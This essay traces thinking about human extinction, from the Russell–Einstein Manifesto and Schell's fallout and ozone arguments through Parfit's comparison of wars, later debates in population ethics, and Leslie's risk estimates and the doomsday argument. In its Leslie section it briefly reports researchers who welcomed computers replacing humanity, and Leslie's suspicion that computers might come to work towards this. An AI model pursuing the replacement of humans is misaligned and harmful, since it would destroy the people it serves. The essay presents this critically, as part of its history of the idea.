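# Early Thinking about Human Extinction: Russell and Einstein, Schell, Parfit, Leslie, Rees and Posner

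## From the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the term "existential risk"

Human extinction means the death of the last human being, with no descendants. Novelists and poets had imagined it since the early nineteenth century, but it became a practical worry only after 1945, when physicists had built weapons that might cause it. Between 1955 and 2004, a short public statement and five books set out most of the questions that researchers now study as "existential risk": whether humanity could end, how likely that is, why it would be worse than a catastrophe with survivors, and how much people should do to prevent it.

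In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned of the hydrogen bomb. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which first appeared in *The New Yorker*, described what a full-scale nuclear war would do to the planet and what it would mean for nobody to come after us. Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing a war that kills nearly everyone with a war that kills everyone. In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie surveyed the threats to human survival and defended a probabilistic argument that extinction may be nearer than it seems. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote *Our Final Century* (2003), largely about the dangers of new technology. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying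 economics to law, examined how cost-benefit analysis applies to such risks.

A collapse of civilisation is the loss of organised society with some survivors, who may or may not rebuild it. In early arguments about nuclear war, people often confused collapse with extinction, though most of the physical evidence was about collapse. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, even though nobody dies in 99 cases out of 100.

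### Fallout

In March 1954 the United States tested a fifteen-megaton hydrogen bomb, equal in force to fifteen million tons of TNT, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, analysed the fallout. He recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that his analysis showed the bomb worked in three stages, fission, fusion and then fission again, and so produced far more radioactive fallout than the American authorities were admitting. Rotblat told Russell. That December Russell gave a talk on BBC radio called "Man's Peril", then decided to turn it into a statement for eminent scientists to sign.

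Einstein liked the plan but was too ill to do much, so Russell wrote the text alone, according to an autobiography passage reproduced in McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. On 18 April 1955 Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the captain announced that Einstein had died. Russell found the letter with Einstein's signature waiting at his hotel. The other signatories were Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. All but Infeld had won a Nobel prize or later would, as Blitz points out in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (2000). Russell cared more about political balance than about prizes. Joliot-Curie was a member of the French Communist Party and Infeld worked in Poland, which made it harder to dismiss the statement as Western propaganda, though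 some people dismissed it as communist propaganda. Russell read it to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto said that a war with H-bombs would destroy great cities, but called this "one of the minor disasters" because the world might recover within a few centuries even if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died. The signatories were more worried about radioactive dust. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, exploded near the ground or under water, would send radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink slowly over an area nobody could predict. The signatories feared that if many such bombs were used, everyone would die, a minority quickly and the rest slowly. The manifesto was therefore already distinguishing in 1955 between catastrophes that allow recovery and those that don't, though nobody had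 named the distinction.

The signatories were careful about the facts. In the copy on Pugwash's site, they say the best authorities agree that such a war "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". Beard and Torres (2024) quote the slightly weaker "might possibly" in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of research on existential risk. The signatories add that no expert will call the worst results certain. They give no radiation dose, number of bombs or probability. Their evidence for the size of the danger is that the men who know most are the most gloomy, which is thin even for a public appeal.

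The manifesto's demands are much bolder than its evidence. The signatories ask humanity to choose between ending the human race and renouncing war. They argue that a ban on H-bombs would be a welcome first step and would ease the fear of a surprise attack, but would not be enough, because both sides would start making the bombs again as soon as fighting broke out. Abolishing war, they say, would take "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". The closing resolution is milder, urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes and to settle all their disputes peacefully.

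The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists. Jawaharlal Nehru offered to host it in New Delhi, and invitations for December 1956 had gone out when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising led Russell to cancel. The organisers then accepted an offer from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957, three of them from the Soviet Union by the count in McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. They formed groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists, and before leaving they set up a permanent organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Participants spoke only for themselves, usually with no journalists in the room. McMaster University credits the movement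 with a crucial part in the test-ban treaty of 1963. The Pugwash Conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

According to Rotblat, Pugwash spent most of its time debating disarmament and arms control. That work required knowing only that a nuclear war would be terrible, not whether it could kill everybody. For a long time many people believed it could, although nobody had set out a detailed scientific argument for this.

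### Ozone

Schell complains that American and Soviet leaders had spoken more or less interchangeably of the end of the warring nations, of civilisation, of mankind and of all life. He distinguishes these outcomes, and his evidence is weaker for the larger ones.

Schell assumes an attack of 10,000 megatons, equal to 800,000 Hiroshima bombs. Soviet forces could carry at most about 17,000 megatons to the United States. He guesses that the real figure was two-thirds of that and subtracts a thousand megatons for the Soviets to keep in reserve. Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT, sketched for him where ten thousand one-megaton warheads might fall. Aiming two at every missile silo would use two thousand, and the rest would cover every town in the country down to 1,500 inhabitants. Three hundred would be enough to annihilate the 60 per cent of Americans who lived in urban centres.

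If the bombs burst on the ground, they would also suck up earth and drop it as fallout, with an average dose across the country of more than 10,000 rems in the first week. (Rems and rads both measure radiation dose, and here they are roughly equal.) Cattle at pasture die at 180 rads, most mammals and birds at under 1,000, pine trees at about the same, and most broad-leaved trees somewhere between 2,000 and 8,000. Many insects and grasses can survive a good deal more, which is why the first part of the book is titled "A Republic of Insects and Grass".

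That would be the end of the United States, but people in Kenya or Argentina would still be alive. To argue that extinction could follow, Schell needs an effect that reaches countries nobody has bombed. He suggests three, and for their size he relies mainly on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences about a 10,000-megaton war.

The estimated effects of worldwide fallout, the fear of 1955, are surprisingly modest. The Academy estimated that each person in the Northern Hemisphere would receive an extra four rems over twenty to thirty years, with a third of that in the Southern, and that deaths from cancer would rise by two per cent. An epidemiologist told Schell that it takes about 150 rems, far more than four, to double a person's risk of cancer, though people in hot spots would receive much higher doses than the average. Dust and smoke would cool the earth's surface by about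 one degree Fahrenheit, on top of a similar cooling from the loss of ozone. That might end wheat-growing in Canada.

Schell's argument therefore depends mostly on ozone. A nuclear fireball burns nitrogen in the air, producing nitrogen oxides. The heat of the explosion lifts these into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone and so let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The Academy estimated that the war it considered would destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone in the north and 20 to 40 per cent in the south, and that full recovery could take up to thirty years. At a 70 per cent loss, an unprotected person would get an incapacitating sunburn in ten minutes, so survivors could hardly go out to grow food. Frederick Urbach, a medical researcher, told Schell that at losses much above 50 per cent the light would begin to injure the eyes of mammals, birds and insects and would in time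 blind them, leaving the insects unable to pollinate plants.

Schell also describes experiments on a single-celled alga that dives to escape strong sunlight. With 16 per cent less ozone, it dies on the way down. He uses this to suggest that the ocean's food chain might go from the bottom up. (The species, *Chlamydomonas reinhardi*, actually lives in soil and fresh water, so the step to the oceans is looser than he makes it look.)

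He does not pretend that this adds up to a proof. Four things would have to happen: a war breaks out, the two sides use all their weapons, the global effects turn out severe, and the living world breaks down under them when it might have recovered. Schell puts no number on any of these. With even odds at every step, just to show how such a chain behaves, the chance would be one in sixteen. He also doubts that anyone could do much better, since the experiment that would settle the matter needs a spare earth. His conclusion is that a full-scale war "could lead to the extinction of mankind", and he calls it a misrepresentation to say either that this is certain or that we can rule it out. (What he then does with the uncertainty, by way of an infinite stake, is a moral argument and not a physical one.)

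Brian Martin, a peace activist in the mathematics department at the Australian National University, read the same sources and concluded that extinction was a remote possibility at most. In *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983), which he submitted to three magazines without success, Martin grants that Schell's is the first carefully argued case for extinction and then tries to refute it.

Martin's best point is that only explosions above roughly one megaton rise high enough to put much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere, and both superpowers were replacing their big warheads with larger numbers of small ones. He therefore calls the ultraviolet threat negligible. He adds that ultraviolet light at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone as at middle latitudes, yet people and animals there do not go blind. That is a good reply to the claim that the world's animals would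 go blind, but a weaker one to Schell's point that a sudden change leaves no time to adapt.

Martin also thinks the attack itself is nearly impossible. He puts the whole Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons, less than half of which would be likely to arrive, whereas killing most of the human race by blast and local fallout would take 10,000 megatons each on America, Europe and China. He expects perhaps 500 million direct deaths in a bad case and several hundred million more if farming or the economy broke down, leaving about four billion people alive. His objection that an ordinary basement cuts radiation by a factor of ten or more fails on his own figures, because a tenth of 10,000 rads is 1,000, a dose he says kills everyone. Tens of millions of Americans survive in his account mainly because real fallout would be patchy.

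Another charge is that Schell states a worst case as a possibility and later treats it as a fact, "with qualifications dropped". This is fair to say of his discussion of the United States. Schell says that the dose of 10,000 rems is an average and that remote areas might get little or nothing, but three pages later he uses the same average to conclude that most of the country's mammals would die. The charge is mostly unfair to his discussion of extinction, where he repeats every qualification when he draws his conclusion. He does go on to argue that we should act as though extinction were certain, but he does so openly and gives reasons.

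### Smoke

Neither Schell nor Martin described nuclear winter, the mechanism that has dominated the subject since. Schell mentioned smoke only in part of a sentence. Martin cited a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could cut sunlight by a factor of between 2 and 150 for months, but he took this to mean one lost harvest and famine in some regions. In December 1983 Carl Sagan, Brian Toon and three colleagues published models in which the smoke brought freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents even in summer, and the term "nuclear winter" came into common use.

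This changed the argument in two ways. Small warheads start fires as well as large ones do, so the trend toward smaller warheads, which had weakened the case about ozone, was no longer much comfort. A worldwide failure of harvests could also kill people far from any target, which the older case had trouble showing. Concern about ozone has since returned too. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports climate modelling in which a fairly small war in the tropics does as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

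How bad a nuclear war would be is still unsettled. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage of the causal chain and recommended that research agencies compare their models systematically. It did not assess fallout. In the abstract for *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a CISAC lecture at Stanford, Toon writes that estimates of the death toll range from zero to the entire human population. He thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, fallout about a tenth as many, and agricultural failure ten times as many as the explosions, approaching the population of the planet. Even the highest of his own estimates would leave survivors, so it points to collapse first and to extinction only as a further possibility.

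The feared cause of extinction changed from fallout to ozone loss to smoke while the conclusion stayed the same, which can make it look as if the conclusion came first and the reasons were found later. Schell had answered this objection in advance. Scientists had discovered the major effects of nuclear weapons one surprise at a time, he argued, so it would be odd if the list were complete in 1982. He turned out to be right within two years. Past surprises are a reason to keep the possibility of extinction open, but they don't show how likely it is.

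### A name for the risk

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper called *Existential Risks*, which gave the subject its name. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can endure them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and his example of a global but endurable risk is the thinning of the ozone layer. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

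Bostrom's definition covers more than extinction because he thinks what makes such a disaster special is the permanent loss of what humanity might have become, and people can survive and still lose that. Suppose a war leaves a million survivors who have used up the easily reached coal and ore and can never build an industrial society again. This would not be extinction, but most of the future that extinction would take away would still be lost. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang" and this kind of outcome a "crunch", and he adds two classes for futures in which advanced civilisation does arise but realises little of what is worth having. In the same paper he says that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because humanity could recover from it.

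A drawback of Bostrom's definition is that "potential" is a judgement of value, whereas an observer could check whether extinction or collapse had happened. Bostrom had in mind a future in which people use technology to outgrow their present biological limits, and he counts a permanent halt to that development as a disaster even if everyone alive is content. Someone who does not share that hope will not see the halt as a disaster.

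Among the earlier writers, Bostrom drew most clearly on Leslie, from whom he took up the doomsday argument. Leslie had developed it from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter. According to the argument, our place in the order of human births is a reason to think early extinction more likely. Bostrom treated this as indirect evidence and did not rest his case on it. He was also wary of disaster stories, and warned of a "good-story bias", in which people overlook scenarios because they would make dull fiction.

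Historians disagree about where the earlier authors belong in this history. Beard and Torres date the field to the first years of this century and call what came before "prehistory". They group the manifesto with the work of "concerned scientists" and mention Schell among the journalists who helped to build the field. They also give reasons why the idea of extinction came so late. Until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons, naturalists mostly denied that any species could die out. People already had religious accounts of how the world would end, and they thought of themselves as separate from nature. Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists did not agree that anything other than the slow running-down of the universe could kill everyone. Thomas Moynihan, in *X-Risk* (2020), starts much earlier, with Enlightenment thinkers who gave up the belief that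 nature would always replace whatever it lost, so even Russell comes late in his account.

"Prehistory" seems right for Russell and Schell, who wanted to prevent nuclear war and probably wouldn't have expected to be placed in a field that also studies asteroids. It fits Leslie badly, because he surveyed the whole range of natural and man-made threats six years before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", and Bostrom was arguing directly with him.

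## Why killing everyone would be worse than killing almost everyone

A war that killed everyone would cut short billions of lives and stop anyone else from being born. Schell thinks the horror of the deaths makes the second loss hard to see, so he imagines a case in which nobody dies early. A substance gets into the environment and sterilises everyone on earth but does them no other harm. The population ages and shrinks, and after a century or so the last person dies.

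Schell writes, "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." He compares a substance that sterilises everyone with a nuclear war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors on a habitable planet, who might one day restore the population to its old size. The war kills far more people, but only the sterilising substance causes what Schell calls the "second death", the death of mankind as opposed to the deaths of the people in it.

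Reviewing Schell's book for the London Review of Books in 1982, the philosopher Jeff McMahan found two reasons in it why people alive now should mind human extinction. The first is that what people do depends on their having successors. Schell takes from Hannah Arendt the idea of a "common world" of cities, institutions, art and science, which people enter at birth and leave at death. It outlasts every individual but not the species, and Schell thinks love, marriage, art and politics would all wither if people expected nobody to come after them. But he does not want to value future people only as an audience or as heirs. "The works of man are great, but man himself is greater," he writes. Schell's second reason is that we should want people to be born "for their own sakes", because they will have plenty of opportunity to be glad of it.

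Schell refuses on principle to say how much worse this makes extinction. People judge things by their usefulness, justice or beauty, but he thinks nobody can use these standards to measure the worth of mankind, because they all depend on there being people. He also refuses to imagine a god or an alien mourning over the empty earth, because that would add a survivor. He concludes that nothing that matters within human life could justify ending it. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had written in 1958 that mankind might have to stake its existence for the sake of a life worth living. Schell replies that one person can die for others, but mankind can't, because there would be no others left. He thinks extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because nobody would have consulted the future generations.

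A ban is not much help to someone who has to compare risks. If one policy makes extinction slightly more likely and another makes a war with survivors much more likely, Schell's argument gives no way to weigh the two risks against each other.

### The second planet

McMahan thought neither reason was strong enough to support Schell's conclusion. The prospect of having no successors would spoil people's lives, but other things could spoil them just as badly without being as dreadful as extinction. Schell admits this, which is why he adds that people should be born for their own sakes.

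McMahan challenges this argument with a second choice, in which humanity can either stay on Earth or also settle another planet. If ten trillion future people would live on Earth and another ten trillion on the new planet, extinction would deny life to ten trillion people on Earth, and staying on Earth would deny life to the same number on the new planet. If extinction is so bad because of the lives it prevents, then failing to settle the planet is just as bad, and McMahan doubts that Schell would accept this. It should not matter whether a given number of good lives are spread over time or over space, yet Schell seems to care a great deal that humanity continues over time.

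Someone could accept the conclusion and say that leaving the planet unsettled would be a vast loss, which people overlook because nobody dies. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which stresses lost potential, tends to support this view. The alternative is to find something that extinction would destroy but staying on Earth would not. Schell's common world is a candidate, since it can continue without a second planet. Schell's two reasons are stronger together than when McMahan considers them separately.

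Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. The only reason he accepts for caring about the date is personal, which is that people reasonably want others to come after them and remember them, much as they want children.

### The last one per cent

Parfit's bibliography lists *The Fate of the Earth*, but his index shows no discussion of it, so it is unclear whether Schell prompted the comparison on the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. These are obviously in order from best to worst, and Parfit asks whether the gap is wider between peace and the 99 per cent war or between the two wars. He expects most people to choose the first gap, but he believes the second is "very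 much greater".

Counting deaths gives the popular answer. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984. The smaller war would kill 4.75 billion of them and the larger one another 48 million, so the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit reaches the opposite answer by adding that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. That is at least 200,000 times as long as the 5,000 years since the first cities. He also assumes, without saying so, that the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild. If they would, almost all of civilised history lies in the future, and only the larger war would prevent it.

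Parfit thinks two groups who disagree about most things would accept this. Classical utilitarians would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime, because of all the happiness it would prevent. A steady population of 4.8 billion people who each live for seventy years means about 70 million births a year, or 70 million billion over a billion years, which is vastly more people than either war would kill.

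The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit thought the most progress might come in his own subject, ethics without religion, which he says many people have studied systematically only since about 1960. This group's argument doesn't depend on humanity surviving the full billion years, and McMahan's second planet is less of a problem for it. A utilitarian has to count leaving that planet unsettled as a loss as large as extinction, but a second planet adds much less for someone who cares about mathematics, because a theorem only has to be proved once.

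The factual premises matter more than Parfit's brief treatment suggests, because a planet can stay habitable long after its people have died out. Suppose humanity ran a one in a thousand risk each year of dying out from some other cause, so that it could expect to last about a thousand more years. If the survivors of the smaller war multiplied by one per cent a year, they would need about 460 years to get back to 4.8 billion, and all the births missed in the meantime would count among that war's losses. If each death and each missed birth counts equally, the difference between the two wars is only about twice as large as the difference between peace and the smaller war. For the difference to be "very much greater", as Parfit claims, humanity would have to become much safer than this example assumes.

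Parfit's answer depends even more on whether the survivors could rebuild. If their chance of rebuilding is *p*, the smaller war destroys a share 1 − *p* of the expected future, and the larger war also destroys the remaining *p*. If the value of that future far outweighs the deaths, the difference between the two wars is nine times the difference between peace and the smaller war when *p* is 90 per cent, and the two differences are equal when *p* is 50 per cent. So someone who doubted that civilisation could recover from losing 99 per cent of its people could share all of Parfit's values and still give the popular answer.

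The argument also depends on the future being worth having. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* cites Parfit's inconclusive 2011 discussion of this question and David Benatar's opposing view that coming into existence is always a harm. Parfit's main reason for hope was that our successors would be able to prevent most suffering.

### Worse for whom?

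Two pages before the comparison, Parfit admits that he has failed to find the theory of beneficence he needs. He had noticed that large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore who is born. If a careless way of storing nuclear waste kills people in some distant century, those people might never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were still worth living, the policy was worse for none of them. There must be an objection to it, Parfit thinks, but harm to particular people can't be the objection. (He adds that we should if possible hide this from whoever decides about nuclear energy.)

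Adding up happiness gives a reason to object to extinction, but it also leads to what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He hoped that he or someone else would find a "Theory X" without this flaw. One of his two groups therefore bases its view of extinction on a theory he had rejected.

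On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Extinction leaves nobody to miss the future, so the 70 million billion people who would never be born do not count. The difference between the two wars is then 48 million deaths, plus whatever the last people suffer from knowing that they are the last.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue against two philosophers who defend a version of this. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Only a person who bears some burden because of a principle can reject it. If a principle lets people have no children, the children they might have had never exist and bear no burden, so nobody has a complaint. Finneron-Burns still thinks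 extinction would be wrong, for instance because of the early deaths it would involve. The other philosopher, Johann Frick, also thinks it would be wrong, because of the value of humanity as a whole.

Schell's sterilising substance causes no early deaths, but it leaves some people unable to have the children they wanted. Jonathan Glover's version removes that harm too, because everyone swallows a pill that makes their lives as good as possible and leaves them infertile. In a paper published after his death, Parfit imagines everyone choosing to live for a thousand years in exchange for having no children. If an act can't be wrong unless it is worse for someone, they do nothing wrong. Parfit (2017) calls the principles that imply this "deeply mistaken".

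In that paper he suggests that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek use this to answer Finneron-Burns. They argue that she counts only burdens, but people also have an interest in benefits, and a possible person who would be glad to be alive has a reason to object to a principle that rules out their life. Otherwise it is hard to explain why we should not create someone whose life would be nothing but pain, since never existing would not be better for that person either.

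This raises the worry that every use of contraception wrongs somebody. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist can be different in kind from, and weaker than, an existing person's claim to be better off, so the living may take priority. They concede that none of this would force contractualists to change their view. Their argument shows only that contractualists may count the unborn.

Frick argues partly from everyday practice. When a government decides what a safer road is worth, it counts the lives saved and ignores the descendants those people will have. He takes this as evidence that we regard adding people to the world as neither good nor bad. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the government also ignores descendants who will be miserable, though Frick thinks misery counts. They suggest a simpler explanation, that nobody knows how those distant lives will turn out. This seems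 right about roads, but it is awkward for a defender of Parfit, because nobody knows how the next billion years will turn out either.

Parfit thanks Leslie for commenting on the whole draft of *Reasons and Persons*. Leslie thinks that arguments for indifference to extinction themselves threaten human survival. According to Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, his list of "risks from philosophy" in *The End of the World* includes Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism, the view that only the reduction of suffering matters. In *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), he also counts philosophers who see no duty to keep humanity going as a danger.

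Leslie's chapter "Why Prolong Human History?" is meant to answer them. He had argued since the 1970s that to call something good is to say that there is an ethical need for it to exist, and that this need can be real even when nobody is there to feel it. On this view, an empty universe could be worse than an inhabited one even though nobody in it was missing out. If Leslie is right, "worse for whom?" is the wrong question. But someone who thinks that a thing can only be good if it is good for somebody will find the ethical need as doubtful as the conclusion he draws from it.

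### The planet again

Forty years after his review, McMahan argued for the other side in "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation" (2024), using the example of a distant planet to defend the intuition that extinction would be the worst thing that could practically happen. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) sets out McMahan's argument and replies to it.

McMahan argues against the common belief that a child's future misery is a reason not to have it, but its future happiness is no reason to have it. If we could populate a distant planet where a great many people would have good lives and a much smaller number would have lives not worth living, this belief would require us to leave the planet empty, because only the misery would count. McMahan thinks this is plainly wrong, so the happiness of future people must be a reason to create them. The same reasoning applies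 to Earth, where any long future will include some lives not worth living.

Roberts agrees that settling the planet is permissible but gives another explanation. If 99 in every 100 settlers will have good lives, each possible settler has a 99 per cent chance of a good life, and the gamble is worth it for each of them. Parents may take a similar gamble for a child who already exists. This explanation does not require one person's happiness to make up for another's misery. Roberts can therefore keep the principle that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. In support, she argues that leaving one kitten to suffer does not become acceptable because somebody breeds twenty happy ones.

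Roberts accepts that although it is permissible to settle the planet, the world in which we do is worse than the one in which it stays empty, because of the people whose gamble fails. By the same ranking, a long human future with some miserable lives in it seems worse than a painless end. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim she set out to resist.

McMahan's view has difficulties too. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), he ranks the reason to create a happy person below the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway, and further below the reasons not to cause suffering. Roberts quotes the dilemma that results. If the reason to create happy people is weak, so is the case against extinction, and if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. One way out may be that reasons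 too weak to oblige one couple to have one child add up to an enormous reason when 70 million billion lives are at stake. But anyone who adds up weak reasons this way is already close to the utilitarian sum, and has to face the Repugnant Conclusion again.

### Asking the public

Parfit offered no evidence for his claim that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the claim in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. Other groups read about sterilisation instead of death, or about zebras instead of people. Some participants also read an instruction to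 consider the long-term consequences (the "salience" version), or a statement that humanity, if it survived, would recover and live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness (the "utopia" version). The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Smaller groups of 196 Oxford students and 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause saw only the plain and utopia versions.

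The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was the greater one.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Salience | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right that most people would not share his view. Schubert and colleagues replaced his 99 per cent with 80 to make recovery more plausible. This should also have favoured his view by making the last step, from 80 per cent dying to everyone dying, look bigger, since it kills a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth. Even so, fewer than one in four members of the public chose that step as the greater difference in the plain version of the question.

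Schell's sterilisation scenario doubled the share in Britain, which suggests that the deaths do distract people from the lost future. In the United States the rise was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people partly neglect the long term. The salience results fit that conclusion, but half of the British group and most of the Americans still gave the popular answer when reminded of the long term. Some of them may have doubted that humanity would recover, which the salience text presented only as a possibility. The utopia version removes that doubt, and about a quarter of the British and a third of the Americans still didn't agree with Parfit. Perhaps they hold something like a person-affecting view, though the experiment can't show this.

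*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the pain of those who would die, a duty to protect future generations, and the loss of all human progress, which is close to the loss of what Parfit called ideal goods.

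## How likely Leslie and Rees thought the end was

Schell put no number on the chance of extinction, and Parfit could make his comparison without one. In *The end is nigh*, an article announcing *The End of the World*, Leslie (1996) writes that he at first guessed the risk of extinction within five centuries to be about 5 per cent, or roughly one in ten thousand a year.

He calls this a "guesstimate", but he gives reasons for it. The Soviet Union had collapsed but its bombs remained, and he thought the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever. A country that attacked with an engineered disease might vaccinate its own people and find that the vaccine failed. Warming could release methane from the land and the continental shelves, which would cause more warming and release more methane. He also lists the loss of ozone, supernovae, comets, accidents in particle accelerators and a genetically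 modified organism that chokes out all other life. He includes "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, but he thought those were probably two or three centuries away.

For the near future, Leslie worried more about computers of ordinary size. They already controlled nuclear weapons to an extent that governments kept secret, and they ran information systems whose breakdown could be catastrophic. He reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody, since computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived, and at least one said he was working towards this. Leslie suspected that computers might soon be working towards it too. He objected that it was far from clear that a computer, however smart, would be conscious, and that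 a world of unconscious machines would contain no lives worth living.

Some of this is better evidence for collapse than for extinction. Leslie asks whether humans might soon face a disease like myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. If such a disease had infected everyone alive in 1996, about twelve million people would have survived. The article gives no separate odds for each danger. Ten independent dangers at half a per cent each would add up to roughly 5 per cent, so the total can look reasonable even though each figure is a guess.

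### The doomsday argument

Leslie then raised his estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, or about one in a thousand a year, though he had learned of no new danger. The doomsday argument had persuaded him. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had thought of it in the early 1980s but kept fairly quiet about it, and Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, later thought of it independently.

Carter had earlier stated the anthropic principle, that observers can only find themselves in places and times where observers can live. Our surroundings may therefore be very unusual. Leslie thinks that, by the same reasoning, we should not assume they are more unusual than they have to be. Suppose 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size will arise in the history of the universe. If everybody in all of them believed they lived in the first, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

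The doomsday argument applies this to our place in human history. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far and there are only two possibilities. Under "doom soon" the final total will be 200 billion, which we would reach in roughly another 770 years at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. Under "doom delayed" it will be 200 trillion, enough for a million and a half years. The argument starts with a 5 per cent chance of doom soon and assumes you were equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. Your chance of having your actual place in the order, around the 100-billionth, was then one in 200 billion under doom soon and one in 200 trillion under doom delayed.

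Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. You multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| | Doom soon | Doom delayed |
|---|---|---|
| People who will ever live | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Starting probability | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of your place in the order | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
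| Product, multiplied by 200 trillion | 50 | 0.95 |
| Revised probability | 98.1% | 1.9% |

The result depends heavily on how many people the long future would contain, and the argument counts more strongly against a larger future. If doom delayed meant two trillion people instead of 200 trillion, the 5 per cent would rise only to 34 per cent.

Leslie's own estimate was far below 98 per cent. In the abstract of his 1999 paper, he refers to a "weakened form" of the argument, which allows that the world is probably indeterministic. Suppose, for example, that an urn holds ten numbered balls and you draw number 3. Somebody then tosses a coin to decide whether to add ninety more. Your draw is no evidence of how the coin lands. Similarly, if the length of human history depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, our place in it is no evidence of how they will turn out. The argument keeps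 some force because part of what decides how long humanity lasts may already be fixed.

The article gives no calculation that leads to 40 per cent. Someone who thought there was a 38 per cent chance that the argument applied in full, and who otherwise kept to the original 5 per cent, would arrive there. (Later writers often quote the book's figure as 30 per cent.)

### Are we a random draw?

Anyone who uses the argument has to decide which beings to count, and Leslie counts humans. Suppose the 200 trillion consisted of 200 billion humans followed by 199.8 trillion intelligent machines that humans had built. The shift towards doom soon is as large as before if the machines count as some of "us", but there is no shift if they don't, because both possibilities then contain the same number of humans. Someone who leaves the machines out could therefore accept the argument and conclude only that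 humans will soon give way to something else. It is also unclear whether to start counting at the first *Homo sapiens*, at some earlier ancestor, or at the first person who could have understood the argument.

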